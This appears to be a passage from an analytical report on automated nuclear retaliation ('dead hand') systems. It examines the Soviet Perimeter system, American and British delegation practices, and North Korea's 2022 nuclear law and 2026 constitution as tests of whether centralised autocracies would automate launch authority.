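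A line of succession poses little danger to elected governments, which have successors anyway, and a vice-president does not usually gain by killing the president. India has tried to specify in advance every route by which nuclear authority could pass from one person to another. But an autocrat who names an heir gives someone a motive to remove him, and if the heir is a general, the means as well. For example, Arceneaux described a rule in Pakistan that allowed the top military officer to replace the prime minister at the head of the nuclear command if the civilian leadership was "incapacitated or compromised". Officers planning a coup could easily claim that the prime minister was compromised.

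Launch on warning keeps the decision with the ruler, but it fails if the attack comes without warning, whether from an assassin, a commando raid or a missile that his radars miss. It also requires assembled weapons on alert, so a government that keeps its warheads in a depot would have to give up one of its strongest safeguards against its own crews.

Leaders can limit the dangers of pre-delegation by holding all the authority in peacetime and releasing it to commanders only when a crisis begins. Narang expects some states with weak communications to do this. Waiting makes a peacetime coup harder, but the dangers of delegation then arise during a crisis, when they are most serious. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that giving lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely,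 even if neither side crosses the other's declared red lines. Delegation during a crisis is still a serious alternative to automation, because a ruler can adopt it by changing orders and reverse it when the crisis ends.

Automatic retaliation also needs assembled weapons, since a machine cannot fire a missile whose warhead is stored separately. Crews would still have to guard and maintain those missiles, so the ruler would depend on locks to stop the crews from launching them without orders. Automation makes it less of a problem if officers refuse to launch, but it may give more officers access to complete weapons.

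An automatic system resembles the written procedures that assertive states give their officers. An officer who follows a script makes fewer decisions of his own, and a machine makes none. Both can fail because crises rarely unfold as planners expected, but an officer can depart from the script when he sees that it does not fit.

### What regime type adds

Horowitz's argument about autocracies begins with conventional forces. Many autocrats distrust the soldiers who keep them in power, so they organise their armed forces to prevent coups, a practice called coup-proofing. They promote officers for loyalty over skill, and many maintain rival forces to balance one another. Horowitz gives the example of a fighter squadron, whose pilots could turn their weapons on the regime. If the aircraft flew themselves, a small group of loyalists could run a large force from a command post that the regime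 controlled.

Nuclear forces already need few people compared with an army, so saving manpower matters less to the ruler than having fewer people who could refuse or delay an order. This is why Horowitz thinks such regimes might accept more danger from AI.

Horowitz adds in a footnote that Leninist regimes such as China's would be even more prone to centralise. Many autocracies divide power among competing forces, and a large robotic force under one command post would upset that balance. Leninist regimes tend not to divide power this way, so they have no such balance to preserve. But a Leninist party traditionally controls its army through party officials who serve alongside the officers. A ruler with trusted people in every missile unit already has a safeguard against disloyalty, and may feel less need to automate.

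Johnson makes a related argument about crises in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Autocrats who think their regime might fall may assume the worst about an enemy's intentions. If their communications are also failing, or they suspect someone is manipulating their information, Johnson expects them to see more automation as protection against enemies at home and abroad. Engineers could not design and test a retaliation system in the middle of a crisis, but a frightened ruler could switch on an existing one or remove people from a process that was already partly automatic.

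Coup-proofing also makes automation more dangerous, so the regimes with the strongest political motive to automate may be the least able to do it safely. A government that promotes people for loyalty will have fewer engineers and officers who can find a fault in a complicated system, and fewer who dare to report one.

Democracies can distrust their officers too. After the defeat of 1962, and with the army already ruling neighbouring Pakistan, Indian politicians worried about their own generals. They later kept the armed forces so far from nuclear decisions that one account calls this "a policy of segregation". India has centralised command, wary politicians and two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders. Yet it chose civilian custody, codes, shelters and rules of succession, none of which lets a machine decide to launch. India's doctrine probably made this easier, because it plans to use nuclear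 weapons only in retaliation and so can take time to assemble them.

The United States is a different kind of exception because it gives one person sole authority to order a launch despite having no comparable fear of a coup. Specialists at a workshop that Hayes and colleagues describe thought that commands of this kind, with little or no consultation, needed urgent attention, partly because of stories about leaders behaving irrationally. American policy has nonetheless been to keep a human in the loop, a promise the Defense Department made in 2022 and General Cotton later repeated to the Senate.

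### Would such a ruler trust a machine?

A ruler who refuses to share power with his generals may be just as unwilling to share it with a computer. Horowitz concedes that autocrats might resist AI at first for this reason, and notes that leaders try to avoid limiting their own options in a conflict. Johnson likewise thinks commanders are unlikely to give machines launch authority, at least knowingly.

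This objection applies much more strongly to automated launch on warning than to a dead hand. A system that fires on warning could start a nuclear war while the ruler is alive and would rather wait, so a ruler who guards his power has good reason to reject it. A dead hand acts only when he can no longer give orders, so it takes away no power that he could still use. If his enemies know about it, it may also protect him while he lives.

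However, a dead hand must detect that the ruler is gone, and a coup can look much like a foreign attack because the leader stops answering in both cases. Designers can keep a coup from starting a war by adding a second condition, such as sensors detecting nuclear explosions on the country's territory. But the system would then do nothing if an enemy killed the ruler with conventional missiles or commandos. Without the second condition, it would respond to such an attack, but a power struggle or a broken cable could also set it off.

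Automation also gives power to the people who build and maintain the machine. An engineer could hide a way to disable or trigger it, and a ruler who cannot read software would need other engineers to find the flaw. Hayes and colleagues report repeated warnings at the workshop that "complexity is the enemy of security", and that catastrophic accidents can happen even when no component fails. Automation may still benefit the ruler in one respect, because sabotage takes skill and planning, whereas a launch officer can refuse an order on the spot.

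Someone must also decide when to switch the system on. If it is always on, a fault could cause a launch on any day. If only the ruler can activate it, a surprise attack may kill him before he does. He could give a deputy access to the switch, but that would be pre-delegation again, and the deputy might be able to commit the whole arsenal.

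## What did the Soviet Union build, and why?

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Soviet engineers designed a retaliation system called Perimeter. They had to decide who would switch it on and what it would do if nobody responded. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates its entry into service to 1985. The Soviet Union had both features in the hypothesis, because its leaders feared a first strike and very few people could order a launch. Engineers also designed a version that, once activated, could have retaliated without further human decision, but former officials contradict one another about what became of it.

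### A few men in Moscow

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes Soviet nuclear command as centralised from the start. By the late 1960s, missile crews had custody of armed missiles in silos but could not fire them on their own authority. Designers then developed procedures under which the equipment could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the channels that would carry the order. Podvig believes this took a conference call that included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. An attacker who killed or cut off these men early enough might have prevented retaliation even if most of the missiles survived.

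Of the three things retaliation requires, Soviet planners were surer of their weapons than of their leaders' survival or their communications. According to Podvig, American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy the Soviet silos, and planners were fairly confident that many Soviet missiles would survive and could be launched if orders still reached them. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile and warhead tester, later called communications the Soviet Achilles' heel of the late 1960s and early 1970s, because the American cable network had many nodes and the Soviet one was easy to cut.

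Soviet fear of a first strike is well documented. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed former Soviet planners for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. Press accounts of Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 American targeting policy, suggested that the United States might attack Soviet leaders early in a war.

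In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms, reasoned that they could not reach most Soviet missiles and so could only be meant for the leaders in Moscow. The American government said that they could not reach Moscow either. Kataev's department nonetheless regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

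Korobushin also said that satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but that his forces did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, so the leaders had more than ten minutes to deliberate. A Pershing II, however, would have reached its target within about ten minutes of launch.

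Accounts differ on what the leaders would have done with that time. Korobushin said the main aim was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet position was to pre-empt, because well-informed officials doubted that their forces could ride out an attack. Podvig argues that the procedure was to send the preliminary command on warning, then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Perimeter fits Podvig's account best, since a state that expects to fire before the enemy's missiles land has less use for a system that waits for explosions, though a cautious planner might still have wanted one as a backup.

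### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter was normally off. A senior leader could switch it on in a crisis or after a warning, which gave a reserve command post conditional authority to launch. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that the system then began monitoring sensors for signs of nuclear explosions. Leaders had to activate Perimeter before an attack killed them, but they could do so even if they doubted the warning, because activation alone did not launch missiles.

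The sensors looked for ground tremors, light, radiation and sudden rises in air pressure. Using several kinds of sensor made it less likely that the system would mistake something else for a nuclear explosion. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and that they would activate it only in a crisis. He did not say whether an earthquake during a crisis could set it off.

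If the sensors indicated an explosion, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and 15 minutes to an hour (Thompson's figure) passed without further signs of attack, it shut down, on the assumption that someone who could order retaliation was still alive. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

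The officers then had to decide whether to launch. Beudot says there were three. Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who had helped build Perimeter, what he would do alone in the bunker. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Thompson suspects that most officers would launch, since they would have a checklist in front of them and every reason to think their country had just been destroyed.

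If they decided to retaliate, they would fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Korobushin said these rockets' silos could withstand more than twice the blast pressure that ordinary missile silos were built for. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book edited by Podvig, the rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes to unlock the weapons. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews, even if every other communication link had failed. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the order too.

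Perimeter combined pre-delegation with automation. Machines checked whether the conditions had been met for a few officers to use launch authority delegated to them in advance. The officers could still stop the process, but if they went ahead, machines would launch the missiles without the silo crews, who might have been dead or unwilling to fire.

### Was there a fully automatic version?

In the fully automatic version, often called the Dead Hand, the sensors would have fired the command rockets directly. Many writers also use that name for Perimeter as a whole. The main witnesses and researchers disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever deployed the fully automatic version.

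| Source | Connection to the system | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Responsible for control systems in the Strategic Rocket Forces | It exists, nobody needs to push a button, and it is switched on only in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military considered it but rejected it as too dangerous |
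| Kataev, 1993 | Central Committee adviser on strategic arms | Leaders remove a block, and sensors then fire the rockets |
| Surikov, 1993 | Says that he and his staff designed it | The chief of the General Staff rejected it, and it was never built |
| Bruce Blair, 1993 and 2003 | Former American launch officer turned researcher | It became operational |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Helped build Perimeter | Officers in the bunker make the final decision |
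| David Hoffman, 2009 | Journalist and author of a book on the system | Planners designed it, then kept people in the bunker because full automation was too risky |

Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other most directly. Surikov said that his superiors approved the automatic design but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from September 1984, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, Korobushin described as operational a system he had helped to stop. Korobushin may have had a motive to mislead, since he brought up the system while telling an American that Presidential Directive 59 would have been futile. Surikov had less reason to mislead, because a designer would normally prefer to say that his system had worked. But he too was recalling events years later, and the interviewers took notes of both men's answers instead of taping them.

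Kataev's testimony is harder to dismiss because he described the mechanism in some detail. He said the command rockets could be fired by order from the centre or, after the leaders had removed a block, by automatic sensors. Asked whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, he said they definitely were by the early 1980s, but he may have meant only the command rockets, which everyone agrees existed, and not the automatic trigger. Danilevich also said at first that a command rocket would launch after seismic activity indicated a massive strike, but later in the same interview he said the Soviet side had rejected the idea of an automatic system and never developed one in practice.

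Researchers outside Russia were also divided. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists thought Blair's theory of a Russian "Doomsday machine" unlikely but by no means impossible. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) lists Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga among those who believed the automatic trigger went into service. Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic system and then "built the human firewall".

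The best evidence comes from Soviet documents. Podvig concludes from them that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode to be switched on in a period of high danger, but that the idea had too little support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Most likely, then, engineers designed the automatic trigger, the leadership rejected it, and Perimeter entered service with officers making the final decision. Podvig acknowledges that nobody outside the system knows how much freedom those officers had. An officer ordered to launch whenever three lights come on adds little protection, although he can still refuse.

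The reasons for rejecting the automatic version are clearer. In the original plan, leaders would activate it after the first warning, then send an order to stop it if the warning proved false. If no such order arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch. According to the 2001 chapter, officials worried that they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun. A broken communication link during a false alarm could have started a nuclear war. Danilevich said the automatic version was rejected because of the risk of accidental war. He added that such systems no longer mattered much, because better warning and missiles that could launch in seconds gave leaders more time to consult, and mobile missiles and submarines were very hard to destroy.

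### Perimeter today

Russia inherited Perimeter with the rest of the Soviet command system, which was in poor condition. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, defence minister Igor Rodionov warned in 1997 that the country's nuclear command systems were falling apart. Podvig's 2001 book described Perimeter as a reserve communication channel whose rockets launched only on a human order.

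Later statements suggest that Russia kept Perimeter and probably improved it. Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was still in place in 2009 but at a lower level of alert. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. In its headline on a November 2018 interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, the Interfax news agency said that Perimeter had been modernised, according to Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*.

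Other remarks that journalists connect with Perimeter are much weaker evidence. The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned Perimeter in a report on President Vladimir Putin's call for continued upgrades to nuclear command, but the Kremlin statement it quoted was about nuclear command systems in general. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Medvedev's post was a threat and contained no information about the system.

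None of these statements shows whether people still make the final decision. Podvig thinks Russia's basic command procedures are probably the same as the Soviet ones, because the geography and other conditions that shaped them have not changed. He says some details may differ. No public evidence shows that Russia has added machine learning to Perimeter or brought back the automatic trigger.

### Why keep it secret?

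A system that guarantees retaliation can deter only attackers who know about it, yet Moscow never told Washington about Perimeter. Specialists began writing about it only in the early 1990s. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, said "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when Thompson later described the system to him.

Thompson offers three explanations for why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. Soviet officials were secretive by habit, and they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew about it. The third explanation, which he finds most interesting, is that they built it partly to deter themselves. According to Yarynich and another insider, Alexander Zheleznyakov, Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders who might otherwise launch too soon in a crisis, because they could activate it and wait. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes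 Zheleznyakov as saying the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

Self-restraint is a plausible purpose, and it matches Podvig's account of a procedure designed to let leaders wait for explosions. But it does not explain the secrecy very well. If Soviet leaders knew that they could wait, they had the same reason to do so whether or not the Americans also knew. The system was therefore useful even in secret, but nobody revealed it because of habit and fear of sabotage. The evidence for this purpose also comes mainly from insiders who spoke many years later and had reason to present their work as sensible.

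At least some Soviet officials saw the value of disclosure. The documents that Podvig cites include a proposal to notify the enemy when the automatic mode was switched on, which would presumably have discouraged a decapitation strike. The leadership rejected that mode, so the occasion for such a warning never arose. A later section discusses whether Perimeter made war less likely.

### American and British answers to the same fear

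American leaders also worried about a strike on Washington, and they relied first on pre-delegation. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left too little time to get a decision from the president. By the end of 1959 commanders had detailed instructions. Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept the arrangement in modified form.

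People with delegated authority did not always have much room for judgement. American records declassified in 2012 describe instructions that called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack, even if only one of them had attacked. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing this in October 1968. A general following such instructions could have caused more destruction than a machine programmed to retaliate only against the attacker.

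The United States also made its command posts harder to destroy. The Strategic Air Command kept a command post in the air continuously from February 1961 until July 1990. From the late 1960s, the aircraft could also send launch signals directly to Minuteman missiles, bypassing the crews in the underground control centres. The automatic relay network described earlier helped orders get through, but a person had to issue them.

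The United States also had command rockets from the 1960s until 1991. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System placed radio transmitters on rockets, and later on Minuteman missiles in Missouri, to broadcast a recorded order over a very wide area. The main difference from Perimeter was that the American rockets sent the order to crews who still had to carry it out, while the Soviet ones could launch silo missiles directly. The American system also did not use sensors to launch its rockets.

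Britain was in some ways more exposed than either superpower, because it is small and Soviet missiles in Europe could have reached London within minutes. In the early 1960s its government authorised the head of Bomber Command to retaliate on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach the government. Perimeter's sensors and communication checks later tested for very similar conditions, but in Britain an officer had to judge for himself whether they had been met.

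After submarines took over the main nuclear role in 1969, Britain came to rely on letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes identical letters to the captains of the four missile submarines, who are to open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters may reportedly order the captain to retaliate or not to, leave the choice to him, or put the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. This system lets the prime minister decide calmly and in advance, and it needs no automatic sensors, but the prime minister must trust the captain to recognise that the government is gone and to follow the instructions.

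### How far the comparison supports the hypothesis

The Soviet case supports the part of the hypothesis about vulnerability. Soviet planners feared a first strike, their command system was vulnerable, and they built machinery to retaliate if that system failed. But fear of decapitation alone did not determine how states responded, since American and British leaders shared it and relied mainly on people they had authorised in advance. The Soviet leadership considered a machine that would decide by itself, but apparently chose to keep officers in the bunker involved in the decision.

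There is less evidence that distrust of officers was a motive. In their interviews, Korobushin, Danilevich, Kataev and Surikov did not give fear of a coup as a reason for Perimeter. Soviet designers worried about unauthorised launches, as every nuclear state does, and Podvig reports that they wanted one to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. But Perimeter would have given a few officers control of much of the Soviet arsenal at the worst moment of a war, and a regime that feared its officers above all would have had good reason to choose the fully automatic version instead.

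Some of the safeguards were designed to stop the supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the system would not transmit a launch order without a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would both have had to order staff to generate that signal by hand. The hypothesis concentrates on rulers who distrust their subordinates, but senior people in a centralised system may also want protection against the ruler.

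Several differences besides the type of government could explain why the Soviet Union automated more. It had no warning radars far beyond its borders like the American ones in Greenland and Britain, so its leaders had less time to respond to an attack. It kept most of its striking power in silos, which are easier to connect to an automatic signal than submarines. It also built Perimeter more than two decades after Eisenhower first delegated authority, and sensors and computers were much better by then.

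The American and Soviet cases are not independent. Korobushin said that Soviet engineers developed "a similar but better system" in 1977, after the United States had deployed flying command posts that he believed could launch missiles using a recording of the president's voice. Danilevich also said that the Americans had built a system of command rockets first. The Soviet Union may therefore have automated partly to match what it thought the United States had already built, rather than solely because an insecure autocracy preferred machines.

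## What has North Korea committed itself to?

North Korea has publicly announced an automatic nuclear response. Under a law its parliament passed in September 2022, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. No public evidence shows that it has built a machine to carry out such a strike, whereas the Soviet Union built its Perimeter system and kept it secret. North Korea matters to the hypothesis because no other nuclear state so clearly combines fear of a first strike with centralised command.

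### A growing arsenal under one man

Outsiders can only roughly estimate the size of North Korea's arsenal. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that it held 60 to 100 weapons as of July 2026. He thinks the country can produce material for another 7 to 18 a year, depending on its weapon designs and how it divides its plutonium and enriched uranium among them. If it turned all that material into weapons, it would have about 120 to 260 by mid-2035.

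North Korea has also developed more kinds of missile, from intercontinental ones meant for the United States to short-range ones meant for South Korea. The nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda wrote in 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy* that destroying the whole force was already implausible in 2022 and was getting harder every year. To retaliate, North Korea also needs the one man who can order the weapons' use to survive, and it needs links to crews who may have scattered to remote areas. It has more reason to worry about these than about its weapons.

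North Korea also has poor early warning, according to Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*. The country therefore cannot count on launching on warning, especially against missiles from South Korea, which would arrive within minutes.

Kim Jong Un has good reason to fear an attack on him personally. South Korea's Kill Chain plan calls for pre-emptive strikes on the North's missiles, and possibly its senior leaders, if an attack appears imminent. Another South Korean plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, targets the leadership. According to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, the Trump administration privately updated its plans for a decapitation strike in 2017 (cited in Smith, 2022, *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*). In his speech on the 2022 law, Kim named Kill Chain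 as a justification for having nuclear weapons.

The law gives Kim sole authority over the nuclear forces, placing them under his "monolithic command" and granting him "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons", as quoted in TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*. More recent constitutional changes have removed even nominal checks on him. *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (Oh, 2026) reports that Kim can now veto legislation and that parliament can no longer recall him.

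### The law of September 2022

Article 3 of the law, which covers command, gives Kim the final decision on nuclear use as president of State Affairs, a state office. A 2013 law had given him the same power as supreme commander of the army. The article's second clause sets up a command organisation to assist him. Lee expects its members to come from the State Affairs Commission (the state's top policy body, which Kim chairs), the leading bodies of the ruling party and the armed forces. According to APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the organisation's role will be largely nominal.

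The third clause provides for an automatic strike if a hostile attack puts the system for commanding the nuclear forces "in danger". The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Its targets would include the origin of the attack and the enemy's command.

The condition for a strike is an attack, nuclear or otherwise, that endangers the command system. Bombing a command post could meet this condition even if Kim were unharmed, and a serious cyberattack might too, but Kim's death from illness would not.

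This condition would be very hard to build into a machine. Perimeter's sensors only had to detect nuclear explosions and dead communication links, but no sensor can measure whether a command system is "in danger". If a radio network failed, for example, someone would have to judge whether an enemy had caused it. North Korea could have a stricter, secret technical test, but the published wording reads more like an instruction to people.

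The clause also leaves open whether a computer or a person would launch the strike. An officer who opens sealed orders and follows them also acts "automatically", in the sense that he makes no new decision. This would fit the first clause, which gives Kim all the decisive powers, because he would use those powers in advance by approving the plan.

North Korea's law permits it to use nuclear weapons if it suffers a nuclear attack or judges one to be imminent, if an enemy attacks its leaders or strategic sites even with conventional weapons, or if it wants to stop a war from dragging on or to seize the initiative. The law requires a strike only if the command system is in danger. A government would announce such a requirement if it wanted to convince enemies that killing or isolating its leader would not help them.

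### What "automatically" could mean

Lee takes the clause to describe machinery and thinks it would be excessive to read pre-delegation into it. Lee expects North Korea to try to build something like Perimeter in the long term, if its technology allows. But Lee describes Perimeter as a system that sends out the launch order by itself. The best evidence on the Soviet system suggests that officers in a bunker made the final decision. If so, a North Korean copy would need pre-delegation too. Lee is also forecasting what North Korea will want, and offers no evidence of equipment that it already has.

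Panda told Smith that a technical system of this kind seemed unlikely for now. He expected North Korea to rely on organisational steps instead. For example, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had been killed in a war, and this confirmation would authorise the release of nuclear weapons.

A month before the law passed, the American defence researchers Smith and Bernstein (2022) set out several such arrangements in *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control*, drawing on interviews with more than 20 specialists. Confusingly, they use "automaticity" for a prerecorded order, quite unlike a dead hand, that Kim himself would send if he feared that an attack was about to remove him. The table compares their four basic models with a technical dead hand.

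| Arrangement | Who orders the strike | What it requires | Main drawback for Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dead hand | Sensors and software, perhaps with officers making the last decision | Sensors, surviving links and assembled weapons | A fault or false reading could start a nuclear war |
| "Automaticity" | Kim, by sending a prerecorded order | A working transmitter and a fixed target plan | Fails if he dies or loses contact before sending it |
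| Devolution | A named successor | A separate command post, and crews who know whose orders to obey | Creates a possible rival, who might choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Kim, who then leaves the details to commanders | Commanders able to plan and carry out strikes | He may delegate too late, or too early to keep control of the crisis |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders, if stated conditions arise | Assembled weapons in the field and trust in officers | Mistaken launches, and a hint that others can do his job |

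"Automaticity" and pre-delegation fit the law best, because both let crews fire quickly under an existing plan. Automaticity suits one-man rule but is useless against a surprise attack. Devolution fits the word "immediately" less well, because a successor would have to learn of Kim's death and then decide how to respond. It would also be hard to hide, because crews must know beforehand whose orders to follow. Smith and Bernstein found no clear evidence of devolution, although most of the specialists they interviewed thought Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, was the most likely heir.

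They thought North Korea might be moving towards a hybrid in which front-line units get some authority over short-range weapons while Kim keeps personal control of the long-range ones. But they called the evidence "murky at best" and expected the arrangement to change with Kim's fears. A threat of foreign attack might push him towards pre-delegation, and a threat to his power at home might push him back towards personal control, much as Feaver's framework predicts.

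The law is also a public threat, whatever arrangements exist to carry it out. Cheong Seong-chang of the Sejong Institute, a South Korean think tank, said in the Taipei Times (2022) that Kim "does not need laws to launch a nuclear strike". He thought the law's purpose was to justify nuclear use in advance. Panda saw it as a warning that killing Kim or cutting him off from his forces, even by cyberattack, would not prevent retaliation against the attacker.

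This last reading has the most direct support, since North Korea chose to publish the law and Kim linked it to Kill Chain. The other two could also be true, because a government can announce a threat and also prepare to carry it out. But the announcement might deter enemies even if Kim had prepared nothing, so it is weak evidence that North Korea has either a machine or standing orders.

### The constitution of 2026

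North Korea's parliament amended the constitution in March 2026. South Korea's government released a copy in May, and North Korea posted the text on its web portal, Naenara, in November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the posted text confirmed the changes already described in the press.

Article 89 of North Korea's new constitution explicitly gives Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, command of the nuclear forces. In the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, he also "may delegate" decisions on using them to a state body responsible for nuclear command. The 2023 version put him in command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons.

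Article 89 allows Kim to delegate but does not require him to. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) uses "should" at one point, but "may" in its side-by-side comparison of the old and new articles. Sputnik's *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the Naenara text, also describes delegation as optional. Article 89 sets no conditions for delegation and makes no provision for Kim's death.

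The constitution's text does not support some news outlets' reports that it requires a nuclear strike if Kim is killed. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* and International Business Times UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* both relied on Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, a separate law whose wording on an automatic strike dates from 2022 and refers to danger to the command system. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* cited Article 89 of the constitution, which only allows Kim to delegate. North Korea Leadership Watch's translation skips two articles in the section on parliament, but nothing in the rest of it orders retaliation. The only other article on nuclear weapons, Article 56, describes their purpose as guaranteeing the state's existence and deterring war.

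An enemy attack that killed Kim, the only person with authority over nuclear weapons, would almost certainly endanger the command system, and the 2022 clause would then call for a strike.

The historian Andrei Lankov told The News that "Iran was the wake-up call", because North Korea had seen American and Israeli attacks kill much of Iran's leadership at once. The attacks might explain why Kim wanted to stress the point in 2026, but the automatic clause was already more than three years old. The sentence on delegation may also predate the attacks. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) describes the published constitution as probably a combination of amendments from several sessions of parliament, so outsiders cannot tell exactly when parliament added that sentence.

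Analysts disagree about whether Article 89 changed anything. 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, thinks it very probably made public some plans that had existed for years. It cites the 2022 law as evidence, but that law provides for delegation only if "automatically" refers to orders given to people. The Institute for the Study of War calls Article 89 North Korea's first mention of delegation and sees a move towards looser control, though it concedes that nobody knows whether Kim would delegate. The political scientist Robert Kelly also expects looser control, because of 50 new nuclear-capable rocket launchers that North Korea unveiled in February 2026. Crews who lose contact with the capital in a war cannot use such weapons if they have to wait for Kim's permission.

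If Kim delegated launch authority, it would probably go to people close to him. 38 North identifies the command body as the Nuclear Forces Command, under the commission that Kim chairs. Giving authority to this group would make a rogue launch less likely than giving it to field commanders. But if the group's members sheltered with Kim, one strike could kill them all.

### The "nuclear trigger"

Most of what outsiders know about how the command system works comes from exercises reported by state media. In March 2023 North Korea announced a drill that simulated a nuclear counterattack and involved a "nuclear weapons management system". According to Endtime's *North Korea Tactical Nuke Drill*, North Korea's description of the system resembled American and Russian practice. Nobody could verify the details, but such a system seemed within reach of a country with more than 40 years' experience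 with missiles.

State media call the system Haekpangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Threatening the South with a 'Nuclear Trigger'* describes a drill on 22 April 2024 in which a nuclear crisis alert called Hwasan ("volcano") was followed by the activation of the command system and then by simulated firing of 600-millimetre rockets with mock nuclear warheads. Kim supervised in person, according to AFP's *Kim oversees North Korea's first 'nuclear trigger' drills* (2024). The reported steps include neither a launch without an order nor sensors that detect an attack, although the name suggests a device that fires by itself. On this description, the system resembles the American order relay of 1968 more than it resembles Perimeter.

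38 North's *North Korea Continues to Improve Nuclear Posture* (2025) describes another drill with the system on 8 May 2025, in which units fired some five to eight of the large rockets and at least one short-range ballistic missile. Such drills suggest that crews can fire on orders from the centre when they know an exercise is coming. The 2022 clause applies when the centre is under attack and may be out of contact, and none of these accounts describes crews practising for that.

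An unnamed military source told Daily NK, a news outlet with informants inside North Korea, about orders to review the "nuclear trigger" and clarify the chain of command. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but orders to clarify the chain of command suggest that the system still depends on people.

There is no public evidence that North Korea uses AI in its nuclear warning, decisions or launch procedures. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Kim Jong Un called for developing AI for national defence at the ruling party's 2026 congress, but that could mean drones, cyberattacks or many other things.

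### People or machines?

If insecure, centralised states prefer machines to officers, North Korea should be one of the first places to look for a dead hand. Yet the only explicit provision it has published for passing on nuclear authority names a human organisation. If Kim has already given that organisation real authority, the case is evidence against the claim that distrust of officers leads rulers to automate, because he has strong reasons to distrust his officers and still chose people. But Article 89 leaves the choice to him, so he may have delegated nothing.

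It would be odd, though possible, for North Korea to hide a dead hand as Moscow did, since it shows off its "nuclear trigger" and wants enemies to believe that retaliation is certain. A more plausible defence of the hypothesis is that Kim would like a dead hand but lacks the sensors and communications to build one he could trust. The hypothesis would then be right about his willingness to automate but wrong about what he has done so far, which is all that outsiders can observe.

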